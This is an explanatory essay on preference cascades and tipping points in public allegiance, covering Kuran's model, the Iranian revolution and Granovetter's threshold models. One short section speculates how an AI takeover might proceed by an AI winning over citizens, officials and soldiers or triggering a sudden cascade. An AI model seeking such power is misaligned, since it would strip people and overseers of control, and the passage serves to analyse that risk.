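# Preference cascades and sudden tipping points in public allegiance

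## Public allegiance, hidden preferences and the question of speed

A preference cascade is a chain reaction in which each person who changes the political position they show in public leads others to change theirs. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain how a government can look secure for years and then lose its public support within months or even weeks. One example is the fall of Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the last Shah of Iran. The economist Timur Kuran recounts in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that the CIA studied Iran in September 1977 and judged the Shah's position very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but its analysts took them for minor disturbances that the police could handle. Sixteen months later the Shah went into exile and the monarchy ended.

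Other American officials made the same mistake, some of them much later. About two years before the Shah's exile, State Department analysts expected "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s", in a forecast later published from the archives (Byrne 2019, *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*). In November 1977, CIA analysts gave the Shah an "excellent chance to rule into the next decade", according to the agency's own post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis Mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis 1979). Lim writes in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* that in September 1978 the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought the Shah likely to stay in power for another ten years.

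By then there were clear signs of unrest. In January 1978 a Tehran newspaper had printed an attack on Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric the Shah had exiled in 1964, and seminary students in the city of Qom had rioted. Protests spread through the spring. In September the government imposed martial law and soldiers killed demonstrators in Tehran. Strikes reached the oilfields in the autumn. CIA analysts did not conclude that the Shah might fall until early November, about ten weeks before he left Iran. Khomeini took power on 11 February 1979.

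Some of this surprise can be explained without assuming that Iranians hid their views. The Americans knew very little about Iran. Devlin and Jervis found that the agency had almost no information about how Iranians outside the elite felt. Byrne notes that Washington had for some time gone along with the Shah's demand that American intelligence officers keep away from his opponents. Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, puts more of the blame on the White House, because President Carter's advisers still would not reconsider their faith in the Shah even though the reports from Tehran had become much gloomier by September 1978.

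But people much closer to events did no better. Kuran reports that the leaders of Iran's pro-Soviet communist party thought the demonstrators had no appeal beyond the fanatical fringe. Khomeini declared in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, yet in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Khomeini was abroad and relied on what others told him, so his doubts are imperfect evidence, but a shortage of American spies cannot explain why the revolution's own leader underestimated it.

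Afterwards the causes seemed obvious. Writers pointed to corruption, the brutality of the secret police, the Shah's apparent contempt for Iran's Islamic heritage and the dislocation caused by his economic policies. Kuran accepts that such grievances matter, but he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that many other countries had the same grievances and no revolution. Grievances can show that many people in a country are unhappy, but they don't explain when a revolution will happen or why the participants themselves failed to see the end coming.

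Iran's revolution was not the only one that came as a surprise. Early in 1917 Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, predicted that his own generation would be dead before revolution came to Russia, and the Tsar fell within weeks. On the eve of 1789 Louis XVI regarded the French middle class as his strongest base of support, but it soon became the main force in the revolt against him. Kuran chose these cases because they were surprises, however, and he says that other regimes change hands slowly, for example through long civil wars. Devlin and Jervis, writing about their own field, note that intelligence agencies hold inquiries into the collapses they missed but seldom into the collapses they predicted that never came. The famous cases are therefore evidence that governments can lose support suddenly, but not of how often this happens. Most governments that look secure in a given year are still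 in power the next.

### Why visible support matters

The theory starts from an observation about power that Kuran traces to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. The people who are ruled far outnumber their rulers. Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that because the ruled are always the stronger side, rulers can rely on "nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was as true of military despots as of free governments.

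Soldiers and policemen are also among the governed, and even a ruler with tanks and secret police cannot personally force all of them to obey. Each one obeys partly because he expects the man beside him to obey, and because he expects punishment if he alone refuses. The same is true of the clerk who stamps the papers and the shopkeeper who hangs the ruler's portrait. Each of them can see how other people behave but not what they think.

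According to Kuran, a ruler's survival depends on the opinions people express in public. A government that most citizens privately detest can last a long time if they applaud it, because anyone considering resistance sees others applauding. Some people's public support matters more than others', so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. Different groups can also turn against a ruler at different times. Devlin and Jervis found that Iran's armed forces stayed loyal until very late in 1978 and began to waver only when the Shah himself seemed close to quitting, long after crowds in the streets had turned against him.

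### The basic terms

A person's *private preference* is what they would choose in a secret ballot. Their *public preference* is the position they show to others, whether by speaking, marching, voting with a raised hand or hanging a flag. The two are often the same, but when perceived social or political pressure makes them differ, Kuran calls the result *preference falsification*.

The pressure is essential to the definition. A voter who picks her second-favourite candidate in a private booth because her favourite cannot win is voting tactically, not falsifying a preference, because nobody is pressuring her. A guest who praises a bad dinner for fear of the other guests' disapproval is falsifying a preference, though the stakes are low. Kuran's own examples, in his conversation with Mounk, range from the academic who feigns agreement with a fashionable theory to the Jew in Spain five hundred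 years ago who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. He assumes that people would rather be honest, and that they keep up the pretence only as long as honesty seems worse for them.

How risky it seems to express an honest opinion in public depends on how many others have already done so. A person's *threshold* is the share of others who must join before that person does. Someone with a very low threshold will protest almost alone, while others wait until most of the town has joined. Thresholds vary because people differ in their courage, the strength of their private feelings and what they stand to lose.

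A preference cascade happens when one person's move takes the crowd past the next person's threshold, that person's move takes it past another's, and so on. Kuran described to Mounk the uncertainty facing the first people to speak out. The first critic of a regime does not know whether there will be a second, and the second does not know whether anyone among hundreds of thousands is ready to be third. Sometimes no fourth person joins and the police arrest the three, but in a country that looked just the same the day before, a fourth can bring out thousands.

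### Three changes that look alike

Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 privately oppose the government, but only 5 of them say so. A year later, 95 people publicly oppose it. The 90 new public opponents could reflect three different kinds of change, although to an observer they would all appear to have changed sides.

At least 55 of the 90 have not changed their minds. They already opposed the government and have now revealed it. The other 35 used to support it in private as well as in public. Some of them may have been persuaded by argument or experience. The rest may still prefer the old government but pretend to have switched sides because they have noticed which way things are going. Counting the crowd cannot separate the converts from the pretenders. An honest secret ballot could, though governments that depend on preference falsification do not usually hold one. If 95 people voted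 against the old government, all 35 would have been persuaded, and if only 60 did, all 35 would be pretending.

Outward signs can mislead even a careful observer. Apparently from the middle of 1977, many Iranian women began wearing the chador, the traditional full-length covering. According to reports that Devlin and Jervis collected, many of them wore it to join the protests against the Shah and had not adopted conservative religious views. A visitor might have mistaken the change in dress for a religious revival.

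Persuasion, revelation and pretence need to be kept apart because different things limit how fast each can happen. Persuasion takes time for each person separately. People change their minds after losing a job, hearing a convincing sermon, watching prices rise or arguing repeatedly with a relative, and these things happen to different people in different years. A single shocking event can change many minds at once, but private opinion across a whole country usually moves slowly.

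Revelation needs much less, because people who already oppose the government don't need new arguments against it. They only have to learn that enough others have come forward, and news of a large crowd spreads across a city in an afternoon. Each person who comes forward also adds to the crowd that the next person sees. As a result, revelation may not happen for thirty years and then be largely over in a month. How abrupt it is depends on how thresholds are spread through the population.

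People can pretend to change sides just as quickly, because they respond to the same information and fear being late. As the Shah's defeat began to look likely, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini's camp. Others held out, at great danger to themselves, even after he had gone. Kuran's explanation is that those who most preferred the Shah found it hardest to pretend otherwise. Because of such pretence, new rulers cannot tell converts from opportunists any better than their predecessors could. Kuran suggests that this is one reason revolutionary governments turn so quickly to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders have just watched a government's support disappear and know it could happen to them.

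Real episodes mix all three. Kuran gives the example of Turkey in the Mounk interview. From the 1920s secular governments kept Islam under state control, and resentment built up for decades among religious Turks. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's movement brought that resentment into the open and used it to win power at the start of this century. In its early years the movement also gained genuine new supporters. Then it became repressive and gave other Turks a reason to hide what they thought, while religious observance, by Kuran's account, fell. Kuran gave this sketch in conversation, without figures, and a specialist on Turkey would want to add complications. But it illustrates how one country can go through slow persuasion, quick revelation and a new round of pretence under what looks like a single political movement.

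Whether a change of allegiance was slow or sudden therefore depends on whether we mean public or private preferences. In Iran, public preferences reversed in about a year, mostly in the last few months, but nobody measured private ones. Perhaps most Iranians had disliked the Shah since the CIA helped restore him to power in 1953. Or perhaps many turned against him only after the oil boom of 1973, which widened the gap between rich and poor and made life in Tehran worse. Because of the second possibility, Devlin and Jervis warn against giving much credit to observers who had long called the Shah weak, since they may have been saying so for years before it was true.

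### Why the speed matters for AI

The same ambiguity affects the question of how an AI takeover, in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over human society, might happen. In some accounts, the AI uses force or sabotage. In others, it wins over enough citizens, officials and soldiers that nobody can organise effective resistance. Persuading people one by one might take years, and would probably show up in polls, elections and ordinary argument while objectors still had time to act. If people instead revealed support they had kept hidden, or pretended to support the AI, the early signs might be easy to dismiss, as the first protests in Iran were, and clear warning might come only weeks before the takeover. An AI might also set off the sudden part of a cascade, speed it up or prevent it. Which of these is plausible depends on how each step of a cascade works, beginning with one person's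 decision to keep quiet.

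## Why people hide their political preferences

People often hide their political preferences so routinely that they hardly notice doing it. In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech dissident and playwright Václav Havel imagined the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop who puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" The manager has no particular feelings about its message. He displays the sign because head office sent it with the vegetables, every other shop has one, and he could get into trouble if he left it out.

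Havel thought that a greengrocer who displays the sign "Workers of the world, unite!" is really telling his superiors that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace. He would be ashamed to hang up a sign that said he was afraid. The official slogan spares him that shame, because he can ask what is wrong with workers uniting.

Passers-by don't read the sign. A woman who stops to look at the tomatoes may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour earlier, and the greengrocer wouldn't notice hers either. But everyone sees that slogans are everywhere, and from this they learn what other people are doing and what they had better do themselves. Neither the greengrocer nor the office worker cares about the slogans, but by displaying them, each makes it harder for the other to stop.

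If Havel's greengrocer stopped putting the slogan in his shop window and began to speak his mind at meetings, he would lose his post and be moved to the warehouse for less pay. He would lose his chance of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might not get into university. In Havel's telling, most of the people who punish him have nothing against him. They do it to avoid coming under suspicion themselves.

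The story contains both of the motives that Kuran put into a mathematical model about ten years later, in which people gain from fitting in but dislike pretending. However, the shopkeeper is invented, so the story is not evidence of how real shopkeepers thought, and the dissident who wrote it had reasons to believe that his neighbours' obedience was insincere.

### Reputation against integrity

The model has a government and an opposition, each with leaders who never change their position. Everyone else has a private preference, x, between 0 and 1. A person at 0 fully agrees with the government, and a person at 1 fully agrees with the opposition. In public, each person must back one side or the other.

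People weigh two things when they choose which side to support publicly. The first is reputational utility, which is what a person gains from being known as a supporter of one side. It includes jobs, safety from arrest, and the companionship and sense of importance that members of a movement give one another. Kuran assumes that it grows as the side gains supporters. The second is integrity, since people feel worse the further their public position is from their private one.

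Let S be the share of the population that a person expects to back the opposition in public, so that 1 − S is the share they expect to back the government. Then the utility of backing each side is:

V(0|x) = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) for the government

V(1|x) = F(S) + N(x) for the opposition

V(0|x) is the total utility a person with private preference x gets from publicly backing the government (position 0), and V(1|x) is the total utility from publicly backing the opposition (position 1). f gives the reputational utility of backing the government, and F gives the reputational utility of backing the opposition. N gives the utility of integrity, which rises as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. For example, someone with x = 0.7 gets N(0.7) from backing the opposition but only N(0.3) from backing the government.

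She chooses whichever side gives her the larger total. As S rises, V(0|x) falls and V(1|x) rises, so they can be equal at only one value of S, which is her threshold. The more she favours the opposition, the lower her threshold is. S is only what she expects, because she cannot count the people who would join her. If she believes that she is alone, she will keep quiet even if she is wrong.

### A worked example

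Kuran drew curves and did not commit himself to particular formulas, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that f(s) = 1 + 2s, where s is the government's share of support, that F(S) = 1 + S, and that N(z) = 2z, where z is how close the public position is to the private one. The government is then better than the opposition at rewarding its supporters and punishing everyone else. Setting the two utilities equal gives:

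1 + 2(1 − S) + 2(1 − x) = 1 + S + 2x

S = (4/3)(1 − x)

If the woman at x = 0.7 expects 10% of people to back the opposition, she gets 3.4 from supporting the government and 2.5 from opposing it, so she pretends. At 40% she gets 2.8 either way, and above 40% she joins the opposition. A mild government supporter at x = 0.4 joins at 80% and pretends from then on. People below x = 0.25 never join. A total opponent, at x = 1, has a threshold of zero and is an *instigator*, someone willing to protest even if nobody else does.

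Now suppose the government rewards loyalty more generously, or punishes disloyalty more harshly, so that f(s) = 1 + 3s. The threshold becomes S = 1.25 − x.

| Private preference | Threshold with f(s) = 1 + 2s | Threshold with f(s) = 1 + 3s |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 (total opponent) | 0% | 25% |
| x = 0.7 | 40% | 55% |
| x = 0.4 (mild supporter) | 80% | 85% |
| x below 0.25 | never joins | never joins |

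An extra reward for loyalty can keep anyone from starting a protest, even if nobody has changed their mind about the government. The reward is worth most when almost everyone is loyal, so it deters the would-be first protester far more than the people who would have joined late anyway.

The same change in reverse can produce an instigator where there was none. Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran. President Carter was campaigning for human rights, and the Shah wanted to act before he seemed to be giving in to American pressure, so he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. These popular measures made opposition safer. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, had already argued that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform.

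If this is right, revolts should not simply follow misery. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

### Why the outcome is missing

Neither formula includes what a person would gain from a change of government, so a worker who expects his wages to double after a revolution is no more likely to join than one who expects nothing. Kuran left this out on purpose because one ordinary person's declaration almost never decides who rules. The worker can expect the same government whether or not he joins.

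*The paradox of revolution*, by the economist Gordon Tullock (1971), had started from the same observation. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) gives a simplified version of his argument. Let B be what a person gains if the revolution succeeds, p the probability that their participation decides the outcome, and C what they expect to lose by taking part. Joining is worthwhile only if pB is greater than C. Suppose a new government would be worth ten years' wages to someone with a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome. The expected gain from joining is then little more than a minute's pay, while the person risks prison or death. Everyone would reason this way and stay at home, even if they all wanted the government gone.

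Tullock tried to explain revolutions by looking for rewards that only participants receive. He accepted that some people enjoy the excitement, but not enough to take severe risks for it. He thought the rewards that mattered were government posts, which go to very few people. According to Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Tullock therefore concluded that dictators have little to fear from crowds and much to fear from their own senior officials, and that most supposed popular revolutions are really coups.

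Kuran's main departure from Tullock was the integrity term N. Without it, people join the stronger side as soon as doing so pays better, however much they detest it. Taking N out of the worked example leaves 1 + 2(1 − S) = 1 + S, which gives everyone the same threshold of two-thirds. Nobody would oppose the government until people expected two-thirds of their neighbours to do so, and then everyone would switch at once, including those who loved the government. With N included, opponents come forward earlier and supporters hold out longer. Rewards that differ from person to person, which a follower of Tullock could point to, would also spread the thresholds out, but they wouldn't explain why the Shah's last supporters were the ones who most preferred him, if Kuran is right that they were.

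Apolte fits Tullock's and Kuran's theories into one model and finds the same feedback in both, since people become disloyal more readily when they expect others to do so. The theories differ most in the size of the group, as Tullock had a few dozen powerful men in mind and Kuran a whole population. According to Courtois and colleagues, Tullock later conceded that his article was incomplete and that he had grown less fond of assuming perfect information.

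Both theories assume that people know how little their own participation matters, but some people evidently don't. In October 1989 a large peaceful demonstration in the East German city of Leipzig helped start the collapse of the regime. Research cited by Courtois and colleagues suggests that East Germans thought their own participation could change government policy. They may have been wrong, but a person who overestimates p will take the outcome into account. Those with the most to gain from a new government would then have lower thresholds than Kuran's formulas give them.

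### Anger, dignity and duty

Many people who have studied rebels closely doubt that they calculate in this way. Elisabeth Wood, who studied Salvadoran peasants who had supported a guerrilla movement, found that some of them acted out of moral outrage at what the authorities had done to them or their neighbours. They valued defiance whether or not it helped win the war. Anderson compared villages in Nicaragua and Costa Rica and found that both economic and moral concerns helped explain peasants' political action, with the moral ones more strongly significant. Courtois and colleagues cite both studies as evidence against the view that private material rewards are enough to explain revolt.

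This evidence is a bigger problem for Tullock than for Kuran, who can say that N stands for outrage and self-respect. But if N covers honesty, anger, religious duty and a taste for adventure, then almost any uprising will fit the model once it is over. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1970 that economic theories of politics can "explain" anything this way, because whatever moved people to act can be called an incentive afterwards. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to measure the strength of these motives before anyone protests.

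There is also evidence that N itself changes during an uprising. In *Moral Identity and Protest Cascades in Syria* (2016), the political scientist Wendy Pearlman argues that cascade models explain the brave few who protest first and the many who join once they stand to benefit, but are less able to explain those who join in between, while the risk is still high. She suggests that seeing the first protesters makes other people more aware of their deepest values and increases their need to express them.

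In the illustration, raising N from 2z to 2.5z under the harsher government lowers the total opponent's threshold from 25% to 12.5%, and raising it to 3z brings the threshold back to zero. The mild supporter's threshold rises slightly, because he too cares more about being true to himself. So when repression makes people angry, its effect on protest is uncertain. The economist John Roemer went further in a 1985 model. He assumed that harsher penalties make revolution more likely because they make people angrier, and concluded that a tsar would never impose the harshest penalties available.

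Courtois and colleagues object instead that Kuran cannot explain who protests first. Kuran later suggested that the first protesters overestimate their own influence or feel bound to do their share. Courtois and colleagues find both suggestions inconsistent. They ask how anybody could expect to be followed if everyone is ignorant of what others think, and why people willing to sacrifice themselves were waiting for a spark.

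Kuran has a fairly good answer to the second question. The total opponent in the table has the same convictions in both columns, but will act alone only under the milder government. His willingness to sacrifice himself was limited, and a small drop in the danger was enough to make him act. As for the first question, people can guess what others think without knowing, and some guess more hopefully than others. The 1989 model doesn't explain why one person is braver than another, since Kuran gave everyone the same f, F and N and let only x vary. When Mounk asked him about this, Kuran replied that people naturally vary in courage.

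### Two sides and a single scale

Kuran also assumes that nobody stays neutral. Someone at x = 0.5 could honestly declare a middle position, but political parties deal harshly with freethinkers, so he gives people who do this no reputational utility, which he calls an extreme simplification. His assumption that they always do better by picking a side holds in the worked example only because backing either side brings a reward of at least 1. If that minimum were 0.2, the thresholds in the table would be the same, but some people near the middle would prefer to be honest and belong to neither camp.

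Whether people can stay neutral depends on the country. Havel's greengrocer could not, because a shop window without the official slogan would have counted as disloyalty. Many other governments tolerate people who stay at home and say nothing. The model fits these countries less well, because many people there could stop showing support without joining a protest.

Putting all of politics on one line is another simplification. The crowds that marched against the Shah included clerics, Westernised intellectuals, communists, rich industrialists and bazaar merchants. According to Kuran, Khomeini promised something different to almost every group, so the poor expected him to redistribute wealth, while Marxists expected a democrat who would leave them free to prepare their own revolution. One line is enough to show whether people want the Shah to stay, but not that two people at x = 0.9 may want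 opposite things once he has gone.

### Hiding what one knows

In Kuran's 1989 model, private preferences are fixed at the moment of decision. A worsening economy or a persuasive leader can change them beforehand, but nothing inside the model does. Kuran relaxed this assumption in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, where he argued that pretending for a long time changes what people actually want.

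Kuran argues that a person cannot convincingly fake an opinion without also faking the knowledge behind it. Someone who privately thinks import quotas are harmful, but needs to appear to support them, has to argue for them and keep quiet about the factory that closed because of them. Kuran calls this *knowledge falsification*. The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott found something similar during fieldwork in Malaysia, where poor peasants routinely misled landlords and officials about both what they knew and what they wanted.

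When people hide their objections to a policy, others form their views without hearing those objections in public. Older people may remember them but will not tell their children anything that is unsafe to repeat. Children who never hear a case against the policy may eventually support it sincerely, even if the government forced their parents to pretend to.

Decades of public silence can weaken private opposition, but much more on some subjects than on others. People who queue for bread every morning know from experience that bread is short. But they depend mostly on what others say about foreign trade or life abroad, so silence is more likely to weaken their opposition on those subjects. The size of the hidden opposition after thirty years of pretence is therefore hard to guess. There may be a great deal of resentment, or much less than the regime's exiled enemies imagine.

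### Why revolutions look inevitable afterwards

While people hide their views, a historian or spy has very little evidence of what they think. Once the government falls, the evidence appears all at once. People can now safely complain about the old regime, and many do. Having supported it has become risky, so former loyalists claim that they lost faith years ago. Kuran concludes that later writers will overestimate how much opposition there was before the revolution and suppose that somebody could have seen it.

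He adds two habits of mind that psychologists had documented in experiments. One is the availability heuristic, or relying on whatever information comes to mind most easily. After 1917, Marxist historians noticed the many strikes in Russia in the decades before the revolution, but tended to overlook that there had been far fewer in the last of those decades than in the one before, and that the war had at first brought a wave of support for the Tsar. The other is the representativeness heuristic, which here means expecting a cause to resemble its effect. A great revolution seems to need a great cause, so writers on Iran pointed to the disappointment that followed the fall in oil revenues after 1975. But the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt Turkey, Brazil and India, which had no revolution.

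Knowing about hindsight bias helps only a little. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people trained to guard against it still overestimated what they and others could have known beforehand. Thirty years after Kuran's first article, Kuran and Romero (2019) still held in *The Logic of Revolutions* that revolutions are usually easy to explain afterwards and impossible to foresee, because nobody can observe the main factors that determine whether a person will join a protest.

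None of this proves that any particular revolution was avoidable. If historians would call a revolution inevitable whether or not it was, their doing so is weak evidence either way. Tocqueville was more careful than most and relied almost entirely on documents from before 1789. He found that Frenchmen of all backgrounds had tried to conceal what they used to think. He described the revolution, in a single sentence, as both inevitable and a surprise to the world.

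## How thresholds turn a small change into a large one

A person's threshold determines when that person will join a protest, but the protest's eventual size depends on the *threshold distribution*, meaning how many people have each threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a tiny difference in this distribution can determine whether a crowd riots or goes home. Riots were his main example, but he meant the argument to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it, such as going on strike or walking out of a lecture.

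In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many rioters they must see before joining in. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in, the person with a threshold of 2 sees two and joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The riot ends with one person.

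A pollster could hardly tell the two crowds apart, because their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting that radicals had rioted in one square, while in the other a deranged troublemaker had broken a window in front of solid citizens. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. They are far more willing to riot than either of Granovetter's crowds, but nobody riots because each person is waiting for someone else to start.

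Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to study racial segregation in American cities. In the model from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling 1971), white households differ in how many black neighbours they will tolerate. The least tolerant leave first, which raises the black share of the neighbourhood and drives out households that would otherwise have stayed. A neighbourhood can therefore become heavily segregated even if most of its residents would have accepted a mixed one.

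At the time, many people believed that white residents fled once a neighbourhood was 20% black. In an earlier paper, *Models of Segregation* (1969), Schelling found no reason for a break at that figure. The tipping point depends on how tolerance varies among residents. Kollmann, Marsiglio and colleagues (2021) report that later research on American cities between 1970 and 2000 put it anywhere from 5% to 20%.

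Schelling mostly looked for the levels of participation at which a group could settle. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Granovetter asked which of those levels a group reaches when nobody is participating at the start, and found that a slight change in the group can change that level greatly.

### From thresholds to turnout

Let x(t) be the share of people taking part in round t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. (Both letters meant something else in Kuran's formulas.) Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current turnout takes part in the next round, so:

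x(t+1) = F(x(t))

A round lasts as long as people need to see the latest turnout and react to it. That might be ten minutes in a crowded square, or a week if protests take place every Sunday.

Turnout stops changing, or reaches an *equilibrium*, when the number of people willing to take part, F(x), equals the number already taking part, x. Only some equilibria survive small disturbances. The lecture notes *Threshold Models* (2009) give the example of ten people: nine with thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and one who never takes part. Turnout can rest at 0, 4 or 9. If five people turn up, seven come next time, then eight, then nine. If only three turn up, two come next time, then one, then nobody.

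Four is therefore the tipping point. A protest of exactly four people could go on indefinitely, but if one more person joined, almost everybody else would follow, and if one person left, the protest would end.

### A worked example

Thresholds in a real population are unlikely to form a neat sequence from 0 to 99. Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, in which most people are close to the average and few are far from it. Suppose the average threshold is 25% and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people vary, is 12 percentage points. About two-thirds of people then have thresholds between 13% and 37%. Raising the standard deviation to 13 points widens that range to between 12% and 38%. Anyone with a threshold of zero or below is an instigator.

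| Round | Turnout, standard deviation 12 | Turnout, standard deviation 13 | Newcomers, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 8.0% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.8% | 11.8% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 3.9% | 23.3% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 44.9% | 21.5 |
| 11 | 4.0% | 93.7% | 48.8 |
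| 12 | 4.0% | 100% | 6.3 |

When the thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, the protest stalls at about 4% of the population. When it is 13, everybody joins within twelve rounds. Turnout is only 23% after nine rounds, but it reaches 94% two rounds later.

Growth is slow at first because few people have thresholds as low as 5% or 8%, so each small rise in turnout brings in only a few more. It speeds up as turnout approaches 25%, because many people have thresholds near that level and each rise brings in a great many at once. No massacre or famous speech comes just before the jump, and nobody's threshold changes. The cause is the difference between the two populations, which existed before the first person protested, though a journalist would probably look for it in the week before the jump.

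The early rounds could also mislead a government. The share of the population newly joining the protest falls from 2.7% in the first round to 1.2% in the fourth, so officials might reasonably conclude that the protest was running out of supporters.

### How the quiet equilibrium disappears

Granovetter found that as the standard deviation grows to about 12.2, the final turnout rises gradually to about 6%. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100%.

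When the standard deviation of thresholds is 12, turnout has two stable equilibria, at about 4% and almost 100%, with a tipping point between them at about 8.6%. Widening the distribution gives more people very low thresholds, which raises the low equilibrium and lowers the tipping point. At a standard deviation of 12.2, the low equilibrium and the tipping point meet at about 6% and disappear, a change called a saddle-node bifurcation. Turnout then keeps rising until nearly everyone has joined the protest.

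Turnout grows most slowly just after the low equilibrium disappears. When turnout is near 6%, the number of people willing to take part is only slightly greater than the number already doing so, so each round adds very few. With a standard deviation of 12.5, the same process takes 19 rounds. Turnout stays below 25% for the first 16, then rises from 19% to 31%, 68% and 100% in the last three. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square root of the distance from the critical point, so a population four times closer to it takes about twice as long to get past the slow stage.

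A protest that has stayed around 6% for weeks may therefore have stalled or be about to bring down the government, and its size alone is not enough to tell which.

A small change in the average can have the same effect as a wider spread. If the standard deviation stays at 12 but the average threshold falls from 25% to 24.5%, the low equilibrium disappears and everybody joins. A slightly milder penal code might lower the average that much. In this model, a small cause can produce a large political change, but only if the population is already close to the critical point.

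Many populations have no such critical point. *Threshold Models* describes a population whose thresholds are spread evenly from −40% to 120%, so a quarter of people always take part and an eighth never do. Here F(x) = 0.25 + 0.625x, and turnout settles at two-thirds wherever it starts. Starting from zero, turnout rises to 25%, then 41%, then 50%, in ever smaller steps. If everyone's threshold fell by one percentage point, the final turnout would rise by less than two percentage points.

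The two kinds of population differ in how closely their thresholds bunch together. Turnout can drive further turnout only if F rises faster than x over some range, so that each extra 1% of people on the street meets the thresholds of more than another 1%. This happens around 25% in the bell-shaped example. When thresholds are more spread out, even a complete change of allegiance can happen steadily.

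### Why it is hard to go back

Undoing a cascade can take much more pressure than preventing it would have, a property called *hysteresis*. Suppose again that the standard deviation is 12, and that people leave a protest by the same rule as they join it. When the average threshold falls to 24.5%, nearly everyone joins the protest. The alarmed government then restores the old penalties, which raises the average back to 25%.

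Once almost the whole population is on the street, a small increase in the average threshold does nothing, because a person with a threshold of 25%, or even 60%, still has no reason to go home. The high equilibrium survives until the average threshold passes about 75%. The government must therefore raise the average by about 50 percentage points to end an uprising that an increase of half a point would have prevented.

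When the average threshold is between roughly 25% and 75%, the same population can be quiet or in open revolt, depending on its history. The average could fall from 70% to 25% over thirty years while turnout never rose above 4%, and foreign analysts watching the streets would think the country was stable throughout.

The effect of arrests also depends on their timing. Instigators make up 2.7% of the population with a standard deviation of 13. If the police jailed all of them before the first round, nobody would begin, and turnout would have to reach about 10% some other way before it could sustain its own growth. Jailing the same people by the tenth round would make almost no difference. *Threshold Models* suggests that similar reasoning lay behind the Soviet policy of exiling dissidents to Siberia. However, the police may be unable to identify potential instigators who have not yet protested.

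### Chance and the size of the crowd

The equation describes a population so large that its thresholds match the distribution F exactly. A particular crowd is a sample of that population and may, by chance, lack someone whose threshold is needed for the cascade to continue.

Granovetter imagined a large city in which thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99% and crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and another 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot.

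A city with more gatherings will therefore have more riots, even if its people are no angrier. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, but a city with ten has only a 35% chance. Granovetter suggested this might explain why American cities with larger black populations had more disturbances in the 1960s. It also gives a government that fears unrest a reason to ban football crowds and funerals.

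For almost fifty years, researchers studied these accidents mainly by approximation and simulation. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026), the physicist José Fontanari derived the exact probability that a cascade begun by one instigator stops at any given size. To reach a given size, the cascade needs someone willing to join when one person is active, someone else when two are active, and so on at every stage.

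If thresholds in a population of N people are drawn at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely, the average final turnout is approximately √(π/(2N)). That is about 12% of a population of 100, a little over 1% of 10,000 and about 0.1% of a million. Granovetter's complete chain of 100 rioters is therefore very unusual, as he suspected when he called its equilibrium unstable.

Fontanari then varied the share of people with low thresholds within one family of distributions. Unless loyalists with thresholds close to 100% are very common, average turnout switches from almost nobody to almost everybody around a critical point. The range over which it switches shrinks with the square root of the population, so a population 10,000 times larger has a range 100 times narrower. When such loyalists are very common, turnout rises smoothly from zero after the critical point. The range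 then shrinks only with the logarithm of the population, so going from ten thousand people to a hundred million halves it.

Later in the year, Fontanari (2026) corrected part of this analysis in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*. The way thresholds are distributed matters even in a very large population, where the first paper had assumed that only the number of sufficiently willing people matters. For example, half the population may have thresholds below 50%, but a cascade will never reach them if too few people have thresholds below 5%. The main results about how the switching range shrinks still hold.

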